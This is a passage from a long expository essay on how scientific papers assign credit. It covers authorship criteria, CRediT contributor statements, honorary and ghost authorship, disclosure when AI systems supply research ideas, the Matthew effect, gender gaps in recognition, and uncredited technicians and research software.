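- agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any doubts about its accuracy or integrity

Obtaining funding or supervising a research group is not enough for authorship, and neither is doing essential research without any writing. A technician who spends two years building and running an instrument but never works on the manuscript meets the first condition but not the second. The technician's name therefore belongs in the acknowledgements, even if nobody else could have made the measurements.

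ICMJE tries to prevent this by recommending that everyone who meets the first condition get the chance to review, draft and approve the manuscript, and by warning against using the other conditions to disqualify colleagues. But it is up to the people who control the manuscript to offer that chance. If they don't, ICMJE leaves the dispute to the institution where the work took place, not to the journal's editor.

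The same conditions can keep the person who drafted a paper off its author list. A drug company can pay a professional writer to draft a paper and then ask academics who helped to design the trial to revise and approve it. The academics qualify as authors, but the writer, who had no part in the design or analysis, does not. The journal *Neurology* adopted a broader rule, under which someone could qualify through design, analysis or drafting alone. It also required authors to include any paid medical writer who had written the first draft.

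Computer scientists often publish with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which requires an author to be an identifiable human being, to make substantial intellectual contributions to some part of the work, and to take full responsibility for all of it (ACM, 2023). ACM's examples of a contribution combine research with drafting or revising, so it's unclear whether someone who did only research would qualify.

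Specialists on a team often can't check one another's work, so full responsibility is a demanding standard for them. ACM accepts that it may not hold all authors equally accountable. ICMJE expects authors to know which coauthor is responsible for which part and to have confidence in their coauthors' integrity.

Large collaborations in particle physics base authorship on membership. At ATLAS, a physicist typically qualifies by doing about a year of technical work for the experiment, and is then named on the collaboration's papers, including those that report other members' analyses. This credits the people who build and run the detector that produces the data.

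It also makes publication counts almost useless for judging a member's own work. Khan and Tozal (2025), in *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science*, compare the Google Scholar profiles of the physicist Richard Feynman and a software engineer who belongs to large experimental collaborations. Feynman has 157 publications and 138,773 citations, while the engineer has 1,775 publications and 321,088 citations. Khan and Tozal attribute the engineer's higher totals to participation rather than scientific contribution. The totals can't confirm this explanation, because a member who wrote indispensable software would have the same totals as one who did very little.

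### From authors to contributors

In 1997, writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel made the more radical proposal that journals replace authors with *contributors* and publish what each one had done. Some contributors would also be *guarantors*, who had made an extra effort to check the whole project and would take responsibility for all of it. Without guarantors, contributors might each take responsibility only for their own part, leaving nobody responsible for the whole.

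Rennie had already proposed the idea to journal editors in 1996, but ICMJE would not fully adopt it. One objection was that calling everyone a contributor would make it even less clear who was responsible. As a compromise, ICMJE allowed journals to ask authors what they had contributed, and it later recommended publishing the answers. Journals therefore kept their author lists and added contributor statements.

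At first, authors described their contributions in different ways, which made the statements hard to compare. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which dates from 2014, gives them a common vocabulary. In 2022, the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) published it as a national standard, *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy*. The table sorts its 14 roles by kind of work.

| Kind of work | CRediT roles |
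|---|---|
| Ideas and design | Conceptualization; methodology |
| Carrying out the research | Investigation; software; data curation; resources |
| Analysis and checking | Formal analysis; validation; visualization |
| Management | Supervision; project administration; funding acquisition |
| Writing | Original draft; review and editing |

Most of the names are self-explanatory. "Investigation" means running experiments or collecting evidence, and "resources" means supplying things such as materials, samples or computing equipment.

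An invented paper with four authors might carry this statement:

- **Amara:** conceptualization, funding acquisition, supervision, review and editing
- **Ben:** conceptualization, methodology, software, formal analysis, original draft
- **Chen:** investigation, data curation
- **Dana:** formal analysis, validation, review and editing

A reader learns that Ben wrote the software and the first draft, that Chen collected the data, and that Amara led the group. An author list would not have shown this reliably. If someone later finds a mistake in the code, they know to ask Ben.

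But the statement records only who took part in each task. Amara and Ben are both credited with conceptualization, though Amara may have suggested the topic in a ten-minute conversation and Ben may have spent six months turning it into a testable idea. Chen's two roles could represent a year of difficult experiments or a week of routine ones. Dana may have glanced over the calculations or found an error that would have ruined the paper. A reader also can't tell whether any of the four would have been hard to replace, so the statement doesn't reveal anyone's counterfactual contribution.

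CRediT lets authors indicate roughly how much they did by marking a contribution as lead, equal or supporting, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing documents. A statement could record that Ben led the conceptualization and Amara supported it, but not how much more Ben did. Some journals ask for percentages, but Khan and Tozal point out that these are highly subjective, that coauthors often disagree about them, and that seniority and laboratory politics affect them.

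Under the ICMJE criteria, Chen should not be an author, because Chen's entry lists no writing role. The team could solve this by sending Chen a draft and adding "review and editing" to the entry. ICMJE intends for Chen to comment seriously on the draft, but the entry would look the same if Chen only replied "looks good". This may be one reason why most authors report some writing.

Khan and Tozal also criticise CRediT for making authorship too easy to obtain, since someone could claim a role for supplying materials or commenting on a draft. They misread it as recommending authorship for anyone with one of the 14 roles, but NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* state that the taxonomy isn't designed to determine authorship. Their worry is still reasonable in practice, because a person who did very little can usually find a role that fits, and listing it makes a doubtful authorship look official.

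### How accurate are the statements?

Contributor statements are self-reports, and people don't always give the same answers twice. In a 2007 study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, Vesna Ilakovac and colleagues asked corresponding authors, who handle a paper's communication with the journal, to complete the same contribution form twice. More than two-thirds changed at least one answer about their own work.

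Most individual answers could be stable even though most complete forms are not. On a form with 11 boxes, an author who had a 10% chance of changing each answer would change at least one of them 69% of the time (1 − 0.9¹¹). The broad pattern of a statement is more reliable than any single role in it.

The result also depends on who completes the form. One author often does it for the whole team, and Ilakovac and colleagues found that corresponding authors' descriptions of their coauthors' work often differed from the coauthors' own. Either version may be wrong, since a corresponding author may not know about work done in another laboratory, and coauthors may overestimate their own part.

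False author lists are harder to detect. They can involve honorary authorship or *ghost authorship*, which means leaving out someone who did enough to qualify, or hiding a paid writer. Khan and Tozal describe several ways honorary authorship arises. A team may invite a famous researcher to improve a paper's chances, a senior colleague may pressure a junior one, or researchers may agree to add one another's names to all their papers.

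The most informative survey comes from medicine. Joseph Wislar and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2011) asked corresponding authors about 896 articles published in six leading medical journals in 2008. They received 630 replies, a response rate of 70%. The survey covered what each author had done and whether anyone who deserved authorship or had helped with the writing was missing from the paper. The table compares the results with those of a similar survey of articles from 1996.

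| Share of articles with | 1996 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Honorary authors | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Ghost authors | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Either or both | 29.2% | 21.0% |

Contributor statements became more common between the two surveys, so they may have helped reduce ghost authorship. But public criticism of drug companies' ghostwriting also grew, and the fall in honorary authorship was not statistically significant. Both surveys probably missed some cases, because respondents had often helped decide whose names to include.

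Surveys that ask about experience give higher figures. Ana Marušić and colleagues combined 14 of them in a 2011 review and found that 29% of researchers reported their own or others' misuse of authorship. That figure doesn't measure the share of papers with a false author list, because one well-known honorary author could lead a whole department to answer yes.

### Which journals and conferences require statements?

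Contributor statements are now common in journals but not universal. Library Learning Space (2022) reported that more than 50 organisations, mostly publishers with thousands of journals between them, were using CRediT when it became a national standard. *PLOS ONE* requires its authors to use it. ICMJE strongly encourages but does not require editors to adopt a contributor policy, and its current guidance still refers to "some journals" that publish statements.

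Machine learning conferences ask for less information about who did what. ICLR's paper template has included an optional section for author contributions, and the NeurIPS author checklist has focused on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. ACM recommends using CRediT roles to describe people in the acknowledgements, but its authorship policy doesn't require authors to state their own roles. Machine learning papers therefore often give readers only the author list.

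Many of the same publishers now have stricter rules about AI. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, under which anyone who uses AI should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. ACM once required authors to disclose any AI-generated content, including text. Its updated policy, quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, no longer requires them to disclose help with writing, but it does require a detailed account, in the methods section, of any AI use that bears on the paper's conclusions. This distinction is sensible for judging credit, since a model that corrects grammar has contributed much less than one that designs the study.

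Few authors have disclosed AI use so far. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on manuscripts submitted to medical journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors reported using AI. Actual use is likely higher. At the JAMA Network journals, 68% of the disclosed uses involved correcting or refining language. RheumNow (2026) reported in August that *JAMA* had updated its guidance to require specific disclosure where applicable.

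### When an AI system supplies the ideas

CRediT describes people's roles, but the main ideas in some papers now come from an AI system. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song solved a problem that had been open for decades in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices.

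In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song's description of how the work was done. The model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the result, simplified it and made it clearer.

The three researchers' plain description is much more informative than an ordinary CRediT statement, which could have misled readers about this paper. CRediT's conceptualization role covers both having ideas and setting research goals. If the researchers chose the problem, they could truthfully have claimed the role, and most readers would have assumed that the algorithm was their idea too.

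Other authors have recorded a more even division of work with AI models. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) concerns how to split a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight. Its author reports proving one result for networks in which every point is linked to every other, then giving the proof to GPT-6 Astra, which extended it to all networks. For another result, the author suggested an approach that grew out of a conversation with a colleague, and the model quickly worked out part of it and identified the remaining obstacle. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) credits Claude Opus 5.5 with an initial algorithm, which the human authors then simplified. All three papers could be described as "AI-assisted", although their human authors made quite different contributions.

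Records of who did what help hiring committees, which need to know whether a candidate had an idea or checked one, because the two require different abilities. Readers who want to know what AI systems can do need the same information. When OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, it made the related argument that claiming human authorship of a wholly AI-generated proof would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work (quoted in *Quick clarification on authorship*).

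None of this requires making the AI system an author. ICMJE and ACM both prohibit it, mainly because a model can't take responsibility for errors or agree to take part in an investigation. The *Generative AI Policy* of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) adds that AI tools have no legal standing, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, also affirms that authorship is human.

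Some people would accept an AI coauthor as long as a human took responsibility for the paper. One reader of *Quick clarification on authorship* makes this case, noting that ACM already holds every human author responsible for all of the content. Another argues that whoever takes the credit for a work's strengths should take the blame for its faults. The coauthor proposal would separate credit from blame and gain little, because readers learn less from a model's name in an author list than from one sentence describing what the model did.

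The harder case is a paper to which no person has made a substantial intellectual contribution. OpenAI reported that its system had generated the mathematical arguments in the ten results. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and took responsibility for the results. *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish in an ACM journal. It's not obvious that the staff would meet ACM's criteria, and naming them could suggest that they had found the proofs. The guarantor role that Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed would fit this case better than authorship, because a guarantor could vouch for a proof without claiming to have found it.

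Even a careful disclosure can't show where a model's ideas came from. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model overturned long-standing conjectures about how fast computers can solve several basic problems. Two researchers had already tried the same approach and left it in notes from 2023. When one of them gave the notes and two published papers to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each model refuted a key conjecture in under half an hour, but both failed in all three attempts without the notes.

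The test involved only a few runs, but it shows that an unfinished human idea can determine whether a model succeeds. It doesn't show that the internal model had seen the notes. If a model had learned such an idea in training, the person using the model might not know whom to credit.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose infrastructure for assigning credit and tracking accountability among people and AI agents. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) similarly calls for complete records of how automated systems reach their results. Such records could show what a researcher asked and what the model produced, but they would be much less help in identifying the earlier authors whose work the model had learned from.

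## Who receives more or less credit than their work earned?

When a paper doesn't show who did what, readers often guess from what they already know about the authors, so a well-known author can get credit for a colleague's work. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have plenty will be given more. Researchers have since tested the idea by changing or hiding authors' names, and have looked for a similar gap in credit between men and women.

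### Why joint papers favour the famous

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that eminent scientists received too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. According to Merton, this happened mainly when researchers of unequal fame wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently.

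Readers of a joint paper can't compare what each author did, the way they can when independent discoverers publish separately. A chemistry laureate said that people who saw the laureate's name on a paper tended to forget the other authors. Changing the order of the names does little to help. Laureates often listed their collaborators first, but one expected to receive credit "for the whole thing" even when listed last.

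Some laureates left their own names off papers to protect junior colleagues, but this could leave those colleagues with fewer readers. Merton cites research in which an individual chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and psychologists based 15 to 23% of their reading choices on who the author was. A student who shares a paper with a laureate can therefore become better known even while getting a small share of the credit. Suppose the paper would have 100 readers without the laureate's name and 1,000 with it. If only one in five of the 1,000 remembers the student, that is 200 people, twice as many as could have remembered the student otherwise.

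Junior authors can also recover credit later. One laureate said that employers have doubts about a candidate who has published only with famous people, because they can't tell how much of the work was the candidate's own. If the candidate goes on to do good independent research, colleagues give them more credit for the earlier papers too. But this can only help people who get a job in which they can do more research.

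Merton considered the laureates credible witnesses because they benefited from the effect they described. But they decided for themselves which contributions were comparable, and interviews can't measure the size of the effect. One of Merton's anecdotes comes closer to an experiment. The British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a manuscript that was missing the name of its author, the physicist Lord Rayleigh, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees did this.

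Merton's own article was a case of misallocated credit. In 1973 he acknowledged that it had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's research that the two should have published it together.

### Bias, inference or a different role?

Readers might give a famous author more credit than a coauthor out of bias, either because they favour some people whatever the evidence or because they hold mistaken beliefs about them. They might instead be making a reasonable inference from each author's track record. Or the famous author might really have done more and deserve the extra credit.

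Even a reasonable inference can be unfair to individuals. Suppose senior researchers supply the main idea in 80% of the papers they write with junior ones. A reader who knows nothing else should guess that the senior author had the idea. But when the junior author had it, every such reader makes the same mistake, so the errors don't cancel out as more people read the paper.

The table shows how some tests could separate the three explanations.

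| Test | Bias | Reasonable inference | Real difference in role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show readers the same work under another name | Judgements change | Judgements change | Judgements stay the same |
| Tell readers what each person did | Readers may still favour one person | Credit follows the work | Credit already followed the work |
| Compare readers' guesses with the true averages | Guesses may be wrong | Guesses are about right | Guesses are about right |
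| Follow people who narrowly missed promotion | The undervalued group does better later | Groups do equally well | Groups do equally well |

Changing the name can therefore rule out a difference in role, but it can't separate bias from inference without further evidence.

### Changing the name on the same work

Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming (2008), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, studied a natural experiment at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers and computer scientists agree on the internet's technical standards. Some proposals reached readers with a famous author's name hidden behind "et al.". The researchers found that visible names had a "surprisingly large impact" on whether proposals were published, so better proposals alone don't explain famous authors' success.

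The engineers seemed to use names to decide which proposals deserved their attention, and Simcoe and colleagues found little evidence that they simply preferred high-status authors. Relying on names is sensible when there are more proposals than anyone can read, but a good proposal from an unknown author can fail because few people looked at it. The comparison is valid only if "et al." replaced names for reasons unrelated to the proposals' quality.

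In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem by controlling which name reviewers saw. They used a finance manuscript by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, one of his former PhD students. Smith had more than 54,000 Google Scholar citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. Potential reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's or neither. They were more willing to review the paper when they saw Smith's name, and 821 agreed in total.

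Inoua and Smith wrote the paper together. Among reviewers who saw only Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only Smith's. Inoua's name therefore raised the share recommending rejection by 17 percentage points, and Smith's lowered it by 25.

This doesn't prove the reviewers were biased, since a reviewer who can't check every step may reasonably trust an author with a long record of sound work. But an editor asks for reviews to get independent judgements of the manuscript. If the editor knows the author's reputation and the reviewers also rely on it, the reputation is counted twice in the editor's decision.

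The effect may be smaller for other papers. Reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly divided, and a name can more easily change the verdict on a borderline paper than on one that is clearly excellent or clearly flawed. The difference in status between a laureate and a novice is also about as large as it can be.

### Earlier papers after a prize or a retraction

A prize changes a scientist's status without changing the papers they have already published. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, used this to study scientists who became Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious appointment in biomedical research. They matched papers each scientist had published before the appointment with papers by scientists who were not appointed. Azoulay told The Scientist that the paired papers had indistinguishable citation histories until the appointment.

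Matching matters because, as MIT News points out, an author's status is hard to separate from the quality of the paper. Famous scientists may get more citations simply because they write better papers. But a paper doesn't improve when its author is appointed, so better quality can't explain citations it gained only afterward.

Citations to the winners' earlier papers rose, but only slightly and briefly. The rise was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the winner had relatively low status before the prize. The Scientist reported that it was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals. We would expect this pattern if readers treat a prize as evidence of quality, because they learn more from it when they have little other evidence. If they simply admired winners, it isn't obvious why the journal would matter.

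The small effect suggests that much of prominent scientists' citation advantage has other causes. But it doesn't contradict the large effect in Huber and colleagues' experiment. The prizewinners were already successful, and other scientists had had time to judge their papers. Huber and colleagues' reviewers had to judge a new manuscript, and the two authors' reputations were much further apart.

Reputation also affects who takes the blame. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) examines how the retraction of a joint paper affects citations to its authors' earlier work. Those citations hardly fell for eminent authors but fell substantially for their less eminent coauthors. In the working-paper version, the declines for less eminent authors were especially large when one of their coauthors was eminent.

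This pattern could arise if readers consider who was more likely to be at fault. Suppose one of two authors made a serious error. If both are equally error-prone, there is a 50% chance that each one made it. If readers believe that an eminent author is only a fifth as likely as a junior one to make such an error, they should put the chance that the junior author made it at 5/6, or 83%. The same retraction then hurts the junior author more when the coauthor is eminent.

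A difference in roles could have the same result, since junior researchers often do the hands-on work in which many errors occur. Bias could too, if readers find it hard to believe that someone they admire was careless. Separating these explanations would require knowing who caused each retraction.

### Women's joint papers in economics

In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2021) asked whether universities give women less credit than men for joint papers. They collected the CVs of 613 economists, including 137 women, who came up for tenure (a permanent academic post) at 35 leading US economics departments between 1985 and 2014. About 73% of the men and 52% of the women received tenure, although they had published similar numbers of papers. Economists often list authors alphabetically, so tenure committees can't rely much on the order of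 names to divide the credit.

The table shows the increase in the chance of tenure, in percentage points, associated with each additional paper. The estimates adjust for citations, journal quality, field, department and other differences.

| Additional paper | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Any joint paper | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Joint paper with men only | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Joint paper with women only | 8.4 | 10.4 |

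Women economists who wrote all their papers alone had about the same chance of tenure as comparable men. Among economists who wrote all their papers with others, men had a 72% chance and women about 37%. Sarsons and colleagues estimate that the overall tenure gap of 22 percentage points would have been 8.5 points smaller if women's papers had counted the same way as men's.

The gap for all joint papers is uncertain, as its standard error implies a plausible range from less than half a point to about five points per paper. The evidence is stronger for papers written only with men, where the gap of 6.0 points is four times its standard error. Sarsons and colleagues also inferred some tenure decisions. They assumed that an economist had failed to get tenure if they moved to a clearly lower-ranked university, or left academia, around the usual time of the decision, but some may have left for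 personal reasons.

Men who write a paper together also seem to receive more credit in total than the paper earned. Two male coauthors gain 15.6 points between them, compared with 9.5 for one man who writes a paper alone. Committees consider one candidate at a time, so each may assume its candidate did most of the work.

CVs can't show whether women did less of the work on papers with men, so Sarsons and colleagues looked for indirect signs. Women whose first solo paper appeared in a better journal were no less likely to write with others, which suggests that weaker researchers weren't more drawn to joint work. Adjusting for their coauthors' seniority hardly changed the result. In a separate survey, women and men expected the same benefit from a joint paper, so women probably weren't choosing coauthors to avoid a penalty.

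They also compared economists' work after the tenure decision. If committees had undervalued women's joint papers, women who failed to get tenure should later have outperformed men who failed. The results were too imprecise to show whether they did. The comparison also included everyone who missed tenure, whereas a proper test would compare only candidates close to the borderline.

Sociologists usually list authors by contribution, and Sarsons and colleagues found no evidence that joint papers disadvantaged women in sociology. Being first author was associated with a five-percentage-point higher chance of tenure for both sexes. Clearer author order may have prevented the problem, but sociology also has more women, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

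### Dividing a joint score

Sarsons and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they knew exactly what each person had contributed. In one, online workers took two short quizzes on their own. Another 506 people then predicted how a man and a woman from this group would each do on the second quiz, and earned a small payment for each correct prediction. Some saw both individual scores from the first quiz, while others saw only the sum.

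People who saw the individual maths scores predicted no significant difference between the man and the woman. People who saw only the sum of the two scores predicted that the woman would score 0.24 points lower, out of five. Nobody had worked together on the quizzes, so the lower prediction for the woman can't reflect a belief that one partner had let the other do the work.

Sarsons and colleagues attribute biased credit partly to incorrect beliefs, but the maths predictions were close to the truth, since men had scored 0.21 points higher on average. The predictions are better evidence that people fill in missing information with group averages. Doing so is unfair to a woman who scored above the women's average, even though it isn't a mistake about the group.

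People did misjudge the gender gap on the grammar quiz, where women had scored 0.24 points higher on average. Those who saw only the joint score predicted a gap of 0.10, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers showed people the averages for men and women, the predicted gap grew to 0.84, more than three times the real one. Accurate information about groups can therefore make people's judgments of individuals less accurate.

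The second experiment involved 479 professional recruiters. They chose candidates for tasks on which men and women perform about equally well, and their pay depended on how well the chosen candidates had performed. When recruiters saw individual scores, the candidate's gender made no difference. When they saw only a pair's joint score, gender had no significant effect overall, but male and female recruiters had opposite preferences. On a vocabulary task, the estimates imply that, given a man and a woman with otherwise identical records, a male recruiter would pick the woman 43% of the time and a female recruiter would pick her 58% of the time.

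Recruiters' beliefs about which sex was better at the task explained much of the difference. But among male recruiters on the vocabulary task, a significant preference for men remained after the researchers accounted for beliefs, which suggests that some of the difference came from a preference for men as such. The experiments make biased credit in tenure decisions more plausible but don't establish it, because a tenure committee can read a candidate's papers and ask other economists about them.

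### Newer evidence on the gender gap

The promotion gap between men and women in economics has persisted, but newer evidence doesn't settle whether joint papers cause it. In *Same As it Ever Was*, Ginther, Kahn and Milakhina (2025) followed US economists from 2009 to 2022. In each period, women in economics departments were 24% less likely than men to rise from assistant to associate professor, the promotion that usually comes with tenure. The gap was 19% after adjusting for publications, citations and grants. There was no gap at this stage among economists in other departments, such as business schools, but women there were slower to become full professors.

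Ginther and colleagues didn't separate solo papers from joint ones, so their study is not a replication. But their results suggest that any explanation has to account for differences between departments. Economists in business schools also write joint papers, yet women there were promoted to associate professor about as quickly as men.

*The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) reports that as papers became more surprising or more prescient, gender gaps in disruption scores and journal standing narrowed faster for solo papers than for joint ones. This pattern fits the idea that unclear credit for joint work contributes to the gaps, but the joint papers included those by all-male and all-female teams, which have no credit to divide between men and women.

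Whether men or women receive more citations can depend on which researchers a study compares. *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (2025) matched highly productive men and women with similar records. In one comparison, women could expect 5.1% more citations than men in computer science and 2.6% more in physics. When the study instead started with the most productive men and matched them to the most similar women, men could expect more citations in every field, but the matches were less close.

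### Who gets left off the paper?

Studies of published papers miss people who did the work but were not named as authors. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) used university records to identify who worked in each research team, then checked who was named on its articles and patents. The records covered 128,859 people in 9,778 teams at 36 US universities between 2013 and 2016. Women held over 48% of the jobs but made up less than 35% of the authors, according to Cosmos' *Women scientists are less likely to be credited for their work*.

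At those shares, a woman in the data was roughly 42% less likely than a man to be an author. BBC Science Focus' *Women in science given less credit than men for their contribution* reports a much smaller gap from the study, 13%. Differences in jobs and fields probably explain most of the difference between the two figures. For patents the gap was 58%, according to Northeastern University's *Women are credited less than men for their work in the sciences*.

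Ross and colleagues found consistent results in three sources of data, including a survey of 2,660 researchers about their experiences of authorship. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the university records. But employment records show only who belonged to a team, and two postdoctoral researchers in the same laboratory may have contributed very different amounts to a paper.

*Dissecting the gender divide* (2025) compares men and women who made the same broad type of contribution. In one research role, about 70% of men became authors, compared with 65% of women. The gap was smaller for people who helped with writing, and there was no clear gap in another role. These figures suggest that differences in role explain some, but not all, of the shortfall in women's authorship. However, women and men in the same role might have done different amounts of work.

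Adjusting for role can also hide unfairness, because bias may determine who gets which role. In *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025) analysed more than 10,000 projects at an investment bank and found that the choice of project leaders was crucial in explaining why women were promoted less often early in their careers. Male supervisors favoured men, and women benefited from female supervisors. Women were as interested as men in leading projects, and much of the gap disappeared after a new chief executive arrived.

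If research teams work in the same way, a contributor statement could accurately report that a man led a project and a woman supported it, and readers could credit each of them correctly. The unfairness would have come earlier, when someone chose the leader. To detect it, a study would need to record who wanted each role, who was qualified for it and who got it.

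## Whose technical work goes uncredited?

Some people who do essential research work are never listed as authors. The historian Steven Shapin described an early case in *The Invisible Technician* (1989). The 17th-century natural philosopher Robert Boyle paid assistants to build an air pump, run it and record the results, but his reports seldom name them and tended to mention them when an experiment went wrong. One assistant, Denis Papin, carried out a series of experiments and wrote much of the account, but the book was published under Boyle's name, with Papin's part explained in the preface. Shapin argues that Boyle's contemporaries saw paid assistants as skilled but credited the knowledge to the gentleman who directed them and vouched for the results.

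### Why technical work drops out

Authorship rules can still exclude technicians, because the ICMJE criteria require every author to help write or revise the paper. Few people would now say that technicians contribute only manual skill. At workshops described by the University of Edinburgh (2026), participants considered which of the 14 CRediT roles technicians might fill, and every role received at least three votes.

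Tools create a different problem because they serve many papers at once. Suppose a developer spends 12 months on a program that saves a month of work on each of 50 later papers. The total saving is 50 months, but each paper's authors may consider one month too little to earn the developer authorship. Sciarra (2026), in *On credit attribution and research software*, adds that developers who write software for a whole group help their colleagues publish more but have less time for their own papers. In physics this work often falls to PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, who need publications to get their next job.

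Maintenance is also easy to overlook while everything works. According to HEPI's *'Just a technician?' Not any more!*, colleagues often noticed technical staff only when those staff left or retired and took their skills with them.

### What acknowledgements record

People missing from a paper's author list may be named in its acknowledgements. In *The sum of it all*, Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues (2016) searched the acknowledgements of about a million papers from 2015 and found at least one named person in 36% of them. Social science papers averaged 2.7 authors and 2.8 acknowledged people, while physics papers averaged 10.7 authors and about one acknowledged person. Counting authors and acknowledged people together narrows the gap in team size between fields, so part of that gap comes from different habits of giving credit.

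Many contributors appear in neither the byline nor the acknowledgements. Paul-Hus and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Grit Laudel that combined interviews with an analysis of 133 publications. About half of the contributions Laudel identified received no public recognition, and another third received only an acknowledgement. That leaves roughly one in six that led to authorship, though Laudel counted many kinds of help, including some that nobody would expect to earn authorship.

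Acknowledgements are also a poor guide to technical work. Paul-Hus and Desrochers (2019), in *Acknowledgements are not just thank you notes*, classified 3,754 sentences and found that only half described contributions. Most of the rest were about funding, conflicts of interest and disclaimers. Of the sentences sampled for the word "code", 53% were about funding, presumably because the word referred to grant codes.

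Status also affects who receives thanks. Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues found in *Who are the acknowledgees?* (2020) that women were even rarer in acknowledgements than in author lists. Acknowledged people who had published before tended to hold higher academic positions than authors in general. That comparison excludes people who had never published, probably including many technicians.

### How often do papers cite software?

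Researchers can credit a program by citing it, but most only name it in the text. According to *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a study of 90 biology articles found formal citations for 31–43% of software mentions, and larger studies found them for 16–25%. *SoMeSci* (2021) is at the low end, with 513 formal citations for 3,123 mentions. These figures probably overstate how often researchers give credit, since they omit programs that researchers used but never mentioned.

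Most formal citations also point to an article about the software rather than to the software itself. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) reports a study in which 22% of formal citations were to the software itself, and Van-Lane and colleagues give lower figures of 11–16%. Even if 43% of mentions are formal citations and 22% of those are to the software itself, the highest estimates for each, fewer than one mention in ten cites the software directly.

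Citing an article about software is much better than citing nothing, but the article's author list is fixed while the software keeps changing. The 2019 paper that users normally cite for PyTorch, a library that much of AI research runs on, has 21 authors, while thousands of people have contributed code. The paper's citation count can keep rising because of improvements made by people who are not listed as authors.

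Many astronomy papers don't credit the software they use. *Improving Software Citation and Credit* (2015) reports that 4,035 papers had cited the article describing DAOPHOT, a program for measuring the brightness of stars, while another 3,061 mentioned the program without citing it. The record is worse for AIPS and CASA, the two main programs for processing data from the Very Large Array, a radio telescope. About 22,000 papers mentioned the telescope, but only 68 formally acknowledged AIPS and 59 CASA. Not every paper that mentions the telescope used its data, but this could hardly explain so large a gap.

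Programs that other programs depend on are even harder to notice. A researcher may not know that a plotting package relies on a smaller one called isoband. Mockus describes a study of biomedical software in which isoband ranked in roughly the top 1% for its importance to other packages, but no paper in the data mentioned it.

### What happens to people who write code?

Research software engineers, who combine research with software development, report getting fairly good credit for their work. The table gives their worldwide answers, from the Software Sustainability Institute's *Publications and citations*, to a question about what generally happens when their software contributes to a paper.

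| Usual form of credit | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main author | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Co-author | 47.1% | 54.4% |
| Thanked in the acknowledgements | 18.4% | 16.3% |
| Acknowledged in the main text | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 16.1% |

The share of engineers who said they usually became authors rose from 53% to 60%, though different people may have answered each time. The answers also cover only papers the engineers knew about. Someone who writes a program for a nearby group will hear about the resulting paper, but the developer of a widely downloaded package may never learn of most of its uses.

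Brown and colleagues compared author lists with GitHub accounts rather than relying on developers' memories. In 28.6% of the 19,900 papers they studied, they found at least one code contributor whom they couldn't match to an author. They checked 200 of these people by hand. Only 39% were clearly not authors, 30.5% appeared to be authors whom the software had missed, and the rest were unclear.

The affected papers had an average of 1.6 unmatched contributors each. If the hand check is typical, between 18 and 32 contributors for every 100 papers really were not authors, depending on how many of the unclear cases were authors. Many had done little, and a person who fixes one bug has no strong claim to authorship. Among the clear non-authors, three quarters had made less than about 11% of their project's commits.

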